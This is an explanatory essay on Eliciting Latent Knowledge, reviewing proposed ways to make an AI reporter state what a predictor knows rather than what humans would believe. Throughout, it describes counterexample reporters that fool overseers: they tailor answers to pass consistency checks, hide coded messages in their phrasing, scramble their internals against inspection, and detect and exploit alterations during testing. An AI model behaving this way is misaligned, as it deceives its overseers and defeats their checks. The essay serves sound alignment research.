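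A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. It could certify that two statements are equivalent even if the proof is too long for anyone to follow. This seems to avoid the problem, because the designer would not need to understand why the statements are equivalent.

The designer would still believe that the two statements are equivalent, because they trust the checker. A simulator of someone who has read the checker's results therefore gives matching answers to both. The test becomes harder if the designer keeps producing new pairs, because the simulator then has to work out which statements are equivalent before anyone publishes a proof. A reporter that only reproduced what people already believed would fail this harder test.

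But the strong simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe can also reason from what people know, including the axioms of mathematics. With enough computing power, it could find the same equivalences as the direct translator. Proofs would help most if working out each equivalence took the simulator more computation than reading the answer from the predictor. That could well be true for hard theorems, but it depends on how the predictor stores its information.

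The designer must also check that the proof's assumptions match the real situation. A checker can prove that switching wins two times in three under one rule for the host and half the time under another, but it can't determine which rule an English description of the game means. In the vault, a proof might show that the diamond is there if the sensors work and register its weight and sparkle. But the proof assumes that the sensors work, which is the part in doubt.

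Machine-checked pairs are therefore most convincing in mathematics and in software with a formal specification. In those fields, a checker can often also determine whether the original statement is true, and the result can serve as a label.

### Giving a character random opinions

The changes so far alter the statement. A designer could instead alter only what the surrounding text says about the observer. In the experiments with Alice, her stated opinion was the same in both halves of each contrast pair, so a probe could follow her opinion and remain consistent. The designer could make two copies of each film review and flip a coin separately for each copy to decide whether Alice calls the review positive or negative.

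| Coin flips | Reporter that repeats Alice | Reporter that gives the review's sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, positive | Answers match | Answers match |
| Positive, negative | **Answers differ** | Answers match |
| Negative, positive | **Answers differ** | Answers match |
| Negative, negative | Answers match | Answers match |

A reporter that repeats what Alice says has an average loss of 0.5, while one that gives the correct sentiment has a loss of zero. The same method works on the random words and resembles colour distortion in the image experiments.

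It also works when Alice only implies her opinion. The worked examples could show her misclassifying companies in one view and athletes in the other. A reporter that infers her answer to a new text about a company would then give the wrong topic in the first view and the right one in the second. Requiring the two views to agree would therefore rule out reporters that infer her opinion, as well as those that only match words.

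The designer can randomise only what the text supplies. A model trained on millions of web pages has already learned that many people think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The designer could add "Most people think it is visible" to one view and "Most people think it is not" to the other. That would penalise a reporter that copies the added sentence, but a reporter that relies on the popular belief stored in the model could ignore the sentence and give the same wrong answer both times. The overseer's own beliefs are equally hard to randomise, because the reporter infers them from the evidence rather than from a stated opinion.

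An opinion can also be evidence, in which case changing it should change the prediction. Suppose the predictor gives a review a 60% chance of being positive, and the prompt describes Alice as an expert who is right 90% of the time. If Alice says "positive", the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, a probability of about 93%. If she says "negative", they fall to 1.5 / 9, a probability of about 14%. An honest reporter's two answers then differ by about 0.79, which gives a loss of about 0.62. Telling the model that a coin flip decided Alice's opinion would remove this problem if the model took that into account.

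### Hiding part of the evidence

A designer can change an observer's beliefs more directly by changing what the observer sees. In the theft where the footage reveals the photograph trick, for example, one view can contain all the footage while the other leaves out the frames in which the thief tapes up the photograph. The diamond is gone in both. A person who watches the full footage says so, but a person who watches the cut version thinks the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates whoever is watching therefore gives different answers for the two views and has a loss of 1.

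If a theft leaves no visible sign, a person believes the diamond is there whether or not frames are masked, so the simulator's answers match. Masking directly penalises the simulator only when some of the evidence reveals the theft, and in those cases people can already write reliable labels.

Even with the penalty on visible thefts, training may not favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to proposals of this kind. When part of the input is missing, a modified human simulator can predict what the missing part contained and output the answer a person would most likely have given after seeing everything. It can also account for the fact that the training set includes an answer only if the person was confident about it.

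Suppose the masked footage still shows someone carrying a ladder and a photograph into the vault, and later leaving with a heavy bag. The modified simulator infers that the missing frames show the theft, and that a person who saw them would say the diamond was gone. A direct translator with the same footage would probably also answer that it was gone, so training can't distinguish the two by their answers. Now suppose the theft leaves no visible sign, but the predictor has inferred that it happened. The modified simulator infers that a person with the full footage would have noticed nothing, so it answers that the diamond is safe.

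The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that drawing conclusions from partial evidence can be harder than from all of it. But any predictor that works from masked footage has the same difficulty. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than direct translation, the modified simulator can be simpler and faster too. The counterexample depends on this assumption, which could be false for a particular model.

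Masking can also penalize the direct translator. If the predictor receives the masked footage, it may lack the evidence it needs. Its probability that the diamond is there might rise from 0.01 with the full footage to 0.90 without the crucial frames, which would give the direct translator a loss of (0.90 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.79. The designer could instead give the predictor all the footage both times and hide the frames only from the imagined observer. The direct translator's answer would then stay the same, but so could the answer of a reporter that simulates a person who had seen everything.

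Other proposals for the prize changed the observer by making the human judgments steadily better. The Alignment Research Center writes H(n) for the judgment of the nth overseer in a sequence. Later overseers are more careful or have had more time to investigate, and their judgments eventually become correct. A designer trains a reporter on H(1) to H(N) and hopes that it generalizes to the truth. The reporter might instead learn H(M) for some M > N, the judgment of a later overseer who is better than any in the training data but still misses some tampering.

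Labelling each training example with its n makes it harder for the reporter to succeed by imitating one fixed overseer, because it has to reproduce the different mistakes of each stage. The designer can then ask for the answer at a very large n. But no real overseer in training could have produced that value, and a reporter that models where its data came from may treat it as an accident, such as a typo, and answer accordingly.

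## Comparing answers across different situations

The tests so far compare answers about a single event. A designer can also compare answers about many events, such as what would happen under thousands of different plans for the vault. A human simulator's answers can be sensible for each plan but form a pattern that makes no sense. Comparing the answers exposes simple simulators that pass every rewording test. A more elaborate simulator can avoid the pattern, and whether training would favour it depends largely on how much computation that takes.

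Christiano and colleagues first imagine two situations with nearly identical actions and footage, where the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably simulating a person. But someone who notices the resemblance may well suspect tampering in both cases, and could then label both. Their more detailed example doesn't require anyone to suspect tampering.

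### Tampering and safe diamonds that rarely coincide

A thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so the footage looks normal. But some plans repeatedly read the same memory location, which looks innocuous but can corrupt nearby memory, a first step towards corrupting the camera's output.

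The predictor accounts for this and gives tampering a 49% chance when a plan includes the action. A person can see the action in the plan but doesn't know what it does, so they still give tampering a 1% chance. Both give the vault a 1% chance of stopping the thief and treat tampering and stopping the thief as independent events.

The footage looks normal if either event happens. For plans with the action, the probability of normal footage is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% by the person's estimate and 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.51% by the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues round these to 2% and 50%.

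If the predicted footage shows a theft, the human simulator answers that the diamond is gone and nobody tampered with the camera. If the footage looks normal, it assigns a probability of 0.01 / 0.0199, or 50.25%, to tampering and the same probability to the diamond being safe. It assigns only 0.0001 / 0.0199, or 0.50%, to both being true, because either one is enough to explain the footage. Multiplying these probabilities by 49.51%, the share of plans with normal-looking footage, gives the simulator's overall figures.

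| Among plans with the action | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 24.9% | 49% |
| Diamond safe | 24.9% | 1% |
| Both | 0.25% | 0.49% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 6.2% | 0.49% |
| Correlation | **−0.32** | **0** |

Christiano and colleagues give the simulator's chance of both as 0.5%, but that figure applies only when the footage looks normal. Across all plans that include the action, the chance is half that, which makes the pattern slightly stronger.

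The pattern appears because the simulator gets its footage from the predictor and its explanations from the person. Let a and b be the person's probabilities for tampering and a safe diamond, and p the person's probability that the footage will look normal. Let w be the predictor's probability that it will look normal. The simulator then reports tampering with probability wa/p, a safe diamond with probability wb/p, and both with probability wab/p. Therefore

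P(both) / [P(tampering) × P(safe)] = p / w

Independent events would give a ratio of 1. Here the ratio is 0.0199 / 0.4951, or about 0.04, so the simulator reports the two events together about 4% as often as it would if they were independent. If the person had expected normal-looking footage more often than the predictor did, the ratio would be above 1 and the correlation would be positive. A designer can therefore compare p with w to tell which kind of correlation to penalise.

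Truthful answers pass this test and the simple simulator's answers fail it, as a separating constraint requires. The misinformed owner passed every coherence test because all their probabilities came from one picture of the world.

The test works best when the person and the predictor disagree strongly about the footage. About 40 plans would be enough to distinguish a correlation of −0.32 from chance. If the predictor expected normal-looking footage only 3% of the time, the simulator's correlation would be about −0.005, and the designer would need roughly 150,000 plans to distinguish it from chance.

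The true answers might also be negatively correlated, for instance if the vault has the resources to stop the thief or to tamper with the camera, but not both. Christiano and colleagues claim that the simulator's answers would still be more negatively correlated whenever w is greater than p. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* disputed this, because the simulator's answers depend on how often the predictor expects normal-looking footage, not on how it relates the two events.

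The commenter seems to be right. Suppose the predictor assigns a 25% probability to tampering, 25% to a successful defence, and zero to both together. The footage looks normal in half the plans, so the simulator's correlation is still about −0.32, but the direct translator's is −0.33. Penalising negative correlations would then slightly favour the simulator.

### Turning the pattern into a penalty

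Christiano and colleagues give a general procedure for adding such tests to training:

1. Choose a quantity that people can describe in words, and list its possible values.
2. Run the predictor on many randomly chosen situations, and ask the reporter for the value in each one.
3. Count how often each value comes up.
4. Have a person judge how implausible those frequencies would be if they came from a direct translator, and convert the judgment into a penalty.
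5. Multiply the penalty by a chosen weight and add it to the reporter's loss on labelled questions.

In the memory example, the "quantity" combines four yes-or-no facts: whether the plan includes the action, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether the footage looks normal. The frequencies of the 16 possible combinations give both the correlation and the predictor's value for w.

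Random sampling would be slow if the action were rare. If one plan in 10,000 included it, the designer would have to run the predictor about 400,000 times to get 40 useful cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest instead searching for tests that the reporter is likely to fail.

The same procedure can check other regularities. People know that a block in one place now will probably be there a moment later, so a reporter's answers should reflect this too. The requirement could also be looser, for example that one event makes another more likely, or that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Looser requirements allow for people's mistakes but rule out fewer false answers, and Christiano and colleagues don't know in general how loose to make them.

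They are hopeful about this approach because a human simulator considers each situation separately. To avoid suspicious patterns, it would have to account for other situations without knowing which ones the designer will compare. They liken this to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, in which a verifier with little computing power questions much more powerful provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply using a manageable amount of memory. Two provers who can't communicate have to tell the same story without knowing what the other was asked, and in general they can't do this for a false story even in exponential time. The verifier can therefore check many more claims by questioning two provers instead of one.

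The analogy is imperfect. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but true answers in the vault can fail the checks because the checks come from people's expectations, some of which are wrong.

### A reporter that learns to look consistent

Christiano and colleagues point out that training might produce a reporter that plays what they call the "look consistent game". Such a reporter predicts what a person would say about each situation, but also adjusts its answers to pass the checks that people can apply. This defeats the test if some false set of answers passes and finding it takes less computation than direct translation.

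For the correlation test, they sketch how such a reporter could start with the human simulator's answers and look for two properties that those answers would link suspiciously, such as tampering and a safe diamond. It works out whether the correlation is positive or negative, then shifts its answers in the opposite direction without changing what they imply about the footage. It repeats this for other properties until the lower consistency penalty outweighs any loss from departing from the simulator's answers.

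In the memory example, it only needs to report "both" more often. The table gives the probabilities each reporter assigns when the footage looks normal.

| Explanation | Human simulator | Cheating reporter | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 49.7% | 41.5% | 98.0% |
| Safe diamond only | 49.7% | 41.5% | 1.0% |
| Both | 0.5% | 16.9% | 1.0% |
| Correlation over all plans with the action | −0.32 | 0 | 0 |

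Over all plans with the action, the cheating reporter reports tampering in 28.9%, a safe diamond in 28.9%, and both in 8.4%. Since 0.289 × 0.289 is also 8.4%, the suspicious correlation has disappeared. But the diamond should be reported safe in only 1% of these plans, and the cheating reporter is further from the truth than the simple simulator was.

A sensible person could arrive at the same numbers. Someone who learned that half the plans with the action lead to normal-looking footage would realise that the action helps either to protect the diamond or to fool the camera. Not knowing which, they might raise both probabilities equally. Raising each from 1% to 28.9% gives the right frequency of normal-looking footage, because 1 − 0.711 × 0.711 is about 49.5%. So a reporter that simulates a person who has seen the predictor's statistics can also pass the test, without looking for ways to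 pass.

The cheating reporter can even appear more consistent than the truth. It can create a positive correlation by reporting "both" even more often, and so move further from the pattern the designer is looking for. The designer could stop rewarding reporters once the correlation reaches zero, but this wouldn't help where the truth itself contains a negative correlation. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this problem is fatal to consistency checks.

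Most of the cheating strategy uses only the person's model of the world, so that part doesn't need more computation as the predictor grows. The exception is working out which way the person is wrong about the footage. The obvious way to do that is to run the predictor on several plans with the same action, which could take more computation than direct translation.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reporter could use a third model, slightly better than the person's model and far smaller than the predictor. In their example, the person's model has N variables, the third has 2N and the predictor has a trillion times N. If the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its size, running the third model 1,000 times takes 2,000N units. One pass through the predictor takes 500 million times as much.

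But a direct translator might not need a full pass. If it could look up the answer in a few variables that the predictor had already computed, it might use less computation than the cheating reporter. The counterexample assumes that the predictor represents the world in such an unfamiliar way that translating each answer takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues say their argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might give direct translation a large computational advantage.

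### Does a small inconsistency matter?

In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader doubted that the smaller third model would be good enough, because it might capture the memory trick but miss stranger forms of tampering that only the predictor captures. The cheating reporter would then fail consistency checks on plans that involved such tampering, while the direct translator would pass. The reader concluded that a designer could adjust the penalty weights so that the direct translator scored better.

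Someone replied that the cheating reporter would be only slightly less consistent and could make up for this by being faster and simpler. For example, suppose the designer adds the inconsistency penalty to a weight λ times the amount of computation. The cheating reporter has an inconsistency of 0.03 and uses 1 unit of computation, while the direct translator has an inconsistency of zero and uses 5 units.

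| Weight on computation (λ) | Cheating reporter's total | Direct translator's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | **0.040** | 0.050 |
| 0.005 | 0.035 | **0.025** |

With these numbers, a low enough weight on computation favours the direct translator. The designer could even use computation only to break ties between equally consistent reporters. As noted in the reply, however, people are wrong about some correlations, so the direct translator might be the less consistent of the two. If its inconsistency were 0.04 instead of zero, it would lose at any weight.

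The reader also asked why a model with 2N variables should correct most of the discrepancies between a model with N variables and one a trillion times larger, when they expected it to correct only a small fraction. The reply was that the huge model might not predict much better than the small one, and that even a rough estimate of a disagreement's size could remove most of the suspicious correlation. The most suspicious correlations would come from the largest disagreements, which the 2N-variable model would probably detect too.

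This is plausible for the average penalty, but the rare exceptions might include the most dangerous plans. If one check in 1,000 involves a form of tampering that the third model doesn't understand, even a penalty of 1 on that check adds only 0.001 to the average. The designer can address this without understanding the tampering, by searching for actions that lead to normal-looking footage much more often than people expect and running most of the checks on those.

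Near the end of the exchange, the reader asked whether any counterexample would remain if the truth always got the lowest consistency penalty. The person replying said it was unclear whether the counterexample could be extended to such a check, but suspected that it could, and said they would be excited to see one. The reader also suggested that a reporter might use the third model only where that model understood everything relevant, and translate directly everywhere else. This would be acceptable because the reporter's shortcuts would never hide anything important.

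### Rewarding answers that vary between look-alike worlds

The correlation test relies on people to judge which patterns are suspicious. Some ELK prize entrants proposed a simpler comparison. They considered two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answer for both, while a direct translator gives different ones. The entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

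The Alignment Research Center gave a counterexample in which the reporter varies its answers at random. The reporter estimates how likely each explanation would seem to a person, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. It uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates random choices. The state differs between the two worlds, so the answers often differ too, but for reasons unrelated to the diamond. Labelled cases don't reveal the problem, because people are nearly certain about those cases, so almost every random choice gives the right answer.

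In the memory example, the random reporter would earn a higher reward than a truthful one, even though it is right about tampering only half the time. When the footage looks normal, a person thinks tampering is about 50% likely, so the random answers carry one bit of uncertainty, the most a yes-or-no answer can have. The true answer is "yes" about 99% of the time, so it carries only 0.08 bits.

A more popular proposal was to reward answers that a second AI system could use, most often to guess the predictor's activations. Random answers might be little use for this, because inferring the activations from them could take too much computation. But the reporter could encode extra information for the second system in its wording. If the reporter had eight ways to phrase "yes", its choice of phrase could carry three bits, more than the answer itself.

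Limiting the reporter to a few fixed answers and requiring them to be consistent would block the simplest codes. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could still hide a message in details the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The designer could drop such irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also doesn't settle many relevant details, including whether tampering took place. The center wasn't sure that a reporter could always hide messages this way efficiently, so it gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

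### Requiring answers to change smoothly

Samuel Marks, who later ran the XOR experiments, proposed penalising abrupt changes instead. He won $20,000, the largest award listed in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the idea with a thief who covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond in place. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. If the camera takes 300 frames a second, the frames are about 3.3 milliseconds apart. The ninth attempt takes 3.9 milliseconds, so at least one frame shows the screen going up. The tenth takes 2.0 milliseconds and can fit between two frames.

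A person who watches the footage sees through the first nine attempts and is fooled by the tenth. The human simulator's answer therefore jumps from "gone" to "there", although the world has hardly changed. The direct translator answers "gone" all ten times. A designer could look for pairs of situations in which the predictor's internal states, z and z′, are close together, and penalise

[f(z) − f(z′)]²

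If the reporter has learned from reliable labels that the diamond is gone in the ninth attempt, this penalty pushes it towards the same answer for the tenth. The penalty in effect extends labels from thefts people can see to similar ones they can't.

True answers sometimes change abruptly too. If a thief reaches a little further in each situation, at some point they get hold of the diamond and the answer changes from "there" to "gone". The Alignment Research Center suggests asking about quantities that people expect to vary smoothly, such as an object's position, but this still requires deciding which worlds are similar.

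The predictor's internal states may be a poor guide to how much two situations differ. Suppose it stores information as sentences in an internal language. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The diamond is not on the pedestal" differ by one word, so their activations might be very close. If the footage looks normal in both situations, the human simulator answers "there" both times and has a penalty of zero, while the direct translator gives opposite answers and has a penalty of 1. The same rule that exposed the simulator in the screen example therefore favours it here.

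Training the predictor to use a smoother representation might help, but nobody knows whether a suitable one exists in general. Even in ordinary physics, small changes can have large effects. A ball that rolls slightly faster may clear a ridge instead of rolling back. The Alignment Research Center hadn't found any definition of smoothness that avoided these problems, or one under which the direct translator was reliably smoother than the human simulator.

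### Keeping the reporters that agree with each other

The last of these proposals compares reporters with each other. A designer trains many of them on different data or from different random starting points, then keeps those that agree with most of the others. One reason to expect this to work is that there is only one set of true answers but many ways to be wrong.

However, human simulators tend to be wrong in the same way because they predict the beliefs of similar people. Suppose 90 of 100 reporters are human simulators and ten are direct translators. After a theft that leaves no visible sign, each simulator agrees with 89 of the other 99 reporters and each direct translator agrees with only nine, so selecting for agreement would throw out every direct translator.

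The Alignment Research Center makes the same objection. Agreement can help only if the group already contains some direct translators, and training even one would solve most of the problem. If training tends to produce a particular human simulator, a rule that rewards agreement will also favor that simulator most.

For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend almost the opposite, which is to train many varied reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any one reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails elsewhere is probably doing something like simulating a person, so its mistakes should usually be reassuring. An alarming answer that no person would have given is therefore worth taking seriously, even if 99 other reporters disagree. In the example above, one direct translator would be enough to stop the plan.

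The reasoning fails if the designer rewards reporters for raising alarms or simply for disagreeing with each other, because their alarms are then weak evidence about the vault. Honest mistakes could also make the rule hard to use. If each of 100 reporters wrongly reported tampering in 1% of safe plans, and their errors were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm in 63% of those plans.

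## Looking at how the answer is computed

The tests so far use only a reporter's answers. A human simulator and a direct translator may compute the same answers in different ways, and a designer who can inspect the computation could penalise the simulator's way. Researchers have proposed several such penalties, and each has a counterexample. Experiments on real language models are somewhat encouraging, because these models represent what a character believes separately from what the text presents as true. But the experiments don't yet show how to recognise a model's own knowledge among everything else it represents.

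### Penalties for size and time

The general recipe adds a penalty to the training loss:

total = loss on labelled questions + λ × penalty

If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same loss on them, so training favours whichever has the lower penalty.

Christiano and colleagues begin with complexity, the amount of information it takes to specify a reporter. A human simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and a way of reasoning with it. A direct translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. Suppose the human picture takes a million units to describe and contains 1,000 concepts. If each concept takes 500 units to translate, the translator takes 500,000 units and is simpler than the simulator. If the predictor represents the world in such unfamiliar terms that each concept takes 5,000 units, the translator takes 5 million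 and is more complex.

The designer could train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The translator then needs only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of the human picture of the world. This helps a lot, but training would still favor the simulator if those few concepts took more than a million units to translate. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on how many units that translation could take as predictors grow.

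A more precise version of the argument uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The people in this example see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks individual cells. A direct translator must store the exact cell pattern of each object, so the translator's size grows in proportion to the number of cells in those patterns. The people's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator may be simpler than the direct translator if the objects are large enough.

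Language models may make this worse, because a reporter could simulate people with less computation by reusing the predictor's representation of them instead of having its own. Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility but set it aside, because preventing the reuse wouldn't stop a reporter from learning to model people by itself.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats a penalty on computing time as more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work out what a person would make of the whole video, while the direct translator may only need to look up something the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the direct translator might have to use a huge number of them for a single answer. The simulator's reasoning doesn't get harder as the predictor grows, so with a large enough predictor the penalty could favour the simulator again.

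That argument fails if human reasoning takes a lot of computation. Working out the contents of an encrypted message, for example, would take a simulator far too long. But the predictor can't decrypt the message either, so neither reporter could answer a question about it. The designer needs questions that people can label reliably and that take a lot of computation to answer from the footage but very little to answer from the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and left the possibility for further research.

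### Reading the footage or what caused it

The predictor computes what will happen in the vault before it computes what the camera will show. A direct translator can read the diamond's position as soon as it is available, but a human simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes last. A designer could therefore penalize each reporter for all the computation used to produce the variables it reads. The penalty would also cover the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest variables and redo the predictor's work.

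Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen rips an hour later. The translator can answer "gone" once the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator can answer "gone" only after the predictor has also computed the rip, because the rip is what would reveal the theft to a person.

However, the predictor may compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. Christiano and colleagues imagine a thief who first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, without leaving any clue, and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice.

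| What the predictor has worked out so far | Will people think the diamond is safe? | Is the diamond safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The thief enters the vault | Unknown | Unknown |
| The thief makes the camera show a safe diamond | **Yes** | Unknown |
| The thief takes the diamond | Yes | **No** |

A reporter that answers "safe" after the tampering reads fewer variables than one that also checks whether the theft happens. Such a reporter need not be a pure human simulator, since it might search for proof either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, and stop when it finds one. If this shortcut saves computation on the labelled cases without causing mistakes, training can favour it.

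ELK prize entrants proposed other limits on what a reporter can read, and the Alignment Research Center gave counterexamples to these too. A reporter that chooses its own variables can take the same shortcut. If the designer fixes the variables in advance, the translator may fail, because a predictor that keeps a list of facts might store the diamond's position in a different place each time. Hiding variables at random, to leave enough for translation but too few for simulation, fails if simulation needs fewer variables than translation. For example, if translation needs any 50 variables and simulation needs any five, every selection large enough for the translator is also large enough for the simulator.

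Some entrants wanted to look for the simulation itself. A human simulator presumably contains a description of how people think, so a second model that reads the reporter's activations should easily predict human behaviour. The center's counterexample is a simulator that scrambles its own workings so thoroughly that no other model can use them. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, a scrambled simulator can still take less computation than a translator.

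### Tying the reporter to one predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might find the diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that would give meaningless answers in a predictor that used those variables for something else. A human simulator needs only the actions and the footage, so it works with any predictor that stores these in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising reporters that work with many predictors.

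Nobody can count those predictors directly, so the proposed algorithm searches for the cheapest alternative predictor that still gives plausible answers through the same reporter. Let R be the reporter's size, D the size of the real predictor, and D′ the cost of the alternative, which is its size plus a charge for any implausible answers. If the real predictor's answers are all plausible, the penalty is

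R + (D − D′)

The part in brackets measures how much of the predictor's detail the reporter could do without. Here are the penalties for some made-up sizes, with the lowest in each column in bold:

| Reporter | Predictor of size 100 | Predictor of size 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 40 + (100 − 90) = **50** | 40 + (5 − 5) = 40 |
| Human simulator | 30 + (100 − 20) = 110 | 30 + (5 − 2) = **33** |
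| Human simulator that memorises the predictor | 130 + (100 − 100) = 130 | 35 + (5 − 5) = 35 |

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, the memorising simulator, stores a description of the real predictor. It behaves like an ordinary human simulator when it detects that predictor and outputs nonsense otherwise. It therefore works with only one predictor, and the stored description is all it adds to an ordinary human simulator.

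That burden is prohibitive for a complicated predictor but small for a simple one. A predictor can be simple to describe and still have a huge number of variables, as a simulation of the Game of Life does. Christiano and colleagues thought the penalty was significantly promising when the predictor is much more complex than the reporter, which is apparently the typical case. Today's language models probably fit that description because they have billions or trillions of learned weights.

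### Changing the predictor's state

Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal that tests a reporter by altering the predictor. With a question about the diamond, the test would go like this:

1. Ask whether the diamond was on the pedestal at noon, and suppose the reporter answers "yes".
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer "no".
3. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what changed.
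4. Ask the reporter other questions, and have a person judge whether the new answers are plausible.

With a direct translator, the change should remove the diamond from the predictor's model of the vault at noon, so the later footage should show an empty pedestal. With a human simulator, the smallest change might alter only the noon footage. Later frames would still show the diamond, because they depend on what is in the vault and not on earlier frames. The simulator would then report that the diamond vanished at noon and came back, which a person would find implausible.

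The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that defeats this test by detecting the alteration. It monitors a fixed set of variables as a signal and simulates a person as usual while the signal looks normal. If someone alters the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond was missing at noon", and simulates a person answering under that supposition. Altering the signal is a much smaller change than removing a diamond from a detailed picture of the vault, so the search in step 2 finds it, and all the later answers are consistent with each other.

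The designer could prevent this by allowing changes only to the variables that represent the diamond. But the designer would have to know where those variables are, and the center doesn't think every predictor stores a given fact in a fixed place.

### The reason a reporter is consistent

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about tracing why a reporter's answers fit together, an approach they admitted was vague. People expect a diamond that is in the vault after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and both reporters' answers meet this expectation. The direct translator's answers do so because the predictor represents the diamond as something that stays put, while the human simulator's do so because the simulator searches for a consistent story that explains the footage. A designer who could trace these reasons could tell the two reporters apart.

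A "reason" here is a way of verifying that the answers will be consistent. The crudest way is to compute the answers for many inputs and check whether they are consistent. A more informative reason might be that one neuron represents the diamond's presence after ten minutes, another represents its presence after eleven, and the two are strongly connected.

The designer could prefer reporters whose consistency has a simple reason, or a reason that depends on the predictor rather than the reporter. The designer could also treat the reason as evidence. Suppose the odds that a reporter correctly matches the predictor's variables to human concepts start at 1 to 1,000. If a correct reporter is 50,000 times as likely as a random one to be consistent for that reason, the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of a correct match. Consistency doesn't raise the odds for a human simulator once the designer sees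 that it searches for consistent stories, because that search would succeed whether or not the simulator matched the variables correctly.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) developed this into a different test, based on why the diamond appears on camera. The designer first finds an explanation for the predictor's forecasts in situations where the diamond looks safe because it is safe. For example, the image might stay the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new plan also leads to footage of a safe diamond, the designer checks whether that explanation still applies. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation fails.

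This test avoids the choice between the two reporters because nobody has to train one. But it requires a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find one inside a large network, and the center had not finished the definition and had no search method.

Researchers have tried simpler versions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used models like the ones that answer wrongly for Bob, and trained detectors to flag cases whose internal features differed from those in trusted data. The detectors did well on some tasks but weren't ready for high-stakes use. They measured only whether the features were unusual and didn't explain the answers.

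The Alignment Research Center has since moved on to other problems. In its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), researcher Mike Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea of checking for the normal reason into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the idea is "mostly on the back burner". Winer describes a plan to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, instead of waiting for bad behaviour to show up in its outputs.

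Winer also addresses scrambled networks. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless. The center therefore plans to record the network's structure as it forms during training.

Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its agenda as two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He sees about a 10% chance that the center will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He still believes explanations would help define a training loss in terms of what causes an observation, which is close to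 the original idea, but says the center hasn't spent much time on this recently.

### Do models keep their own knowledge apart?

The counterexamples only need to be possible, and real language models may be easier to read. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that simple probes could read from a model's activations whether a claim was true from different characters' points of view. Altering these representations greatly changed how well the model answered questions about the characters' beliefs, which suggests the model was using them.

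Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, examined how language models distinguish what a person believes from what is true. They gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and asked either what Anna thought or what colour the cup was. They then copied a small part of the model's internal state from one text into another and checked how the answer changed.

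They found that the models store the colour in one place, the "slot", and select between belief and reality in another, the "router". The slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality. Changing the directions in the activations that controlled the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about the real cup, with 87–95% of the full effect.

The router acts at the end of the question. Copying in its state from a text about a different object in a different colour switched the answer between the cup's believed and real colours every time, and never introduced the other object's colour. Belief and reality had separate routers, nearly at right angles to each other, and each had at most 28% of its normal effect when used in place of the other. Removing the reality router from one model, OLMo-2-7B, cut its accuracy on questions about the real colour from 100% to 2%, while removing random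 directions made almost no difference.

This supports the assumption that models represent belief and reality separately. It also suggests why agreement can't distinguish them. In the one model tested this way, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so the attributed belief persisted across these rewordings. More encouragingly, when a question mentioned neither Anna nor reality, the models gave the real colour 75–100% of the time.

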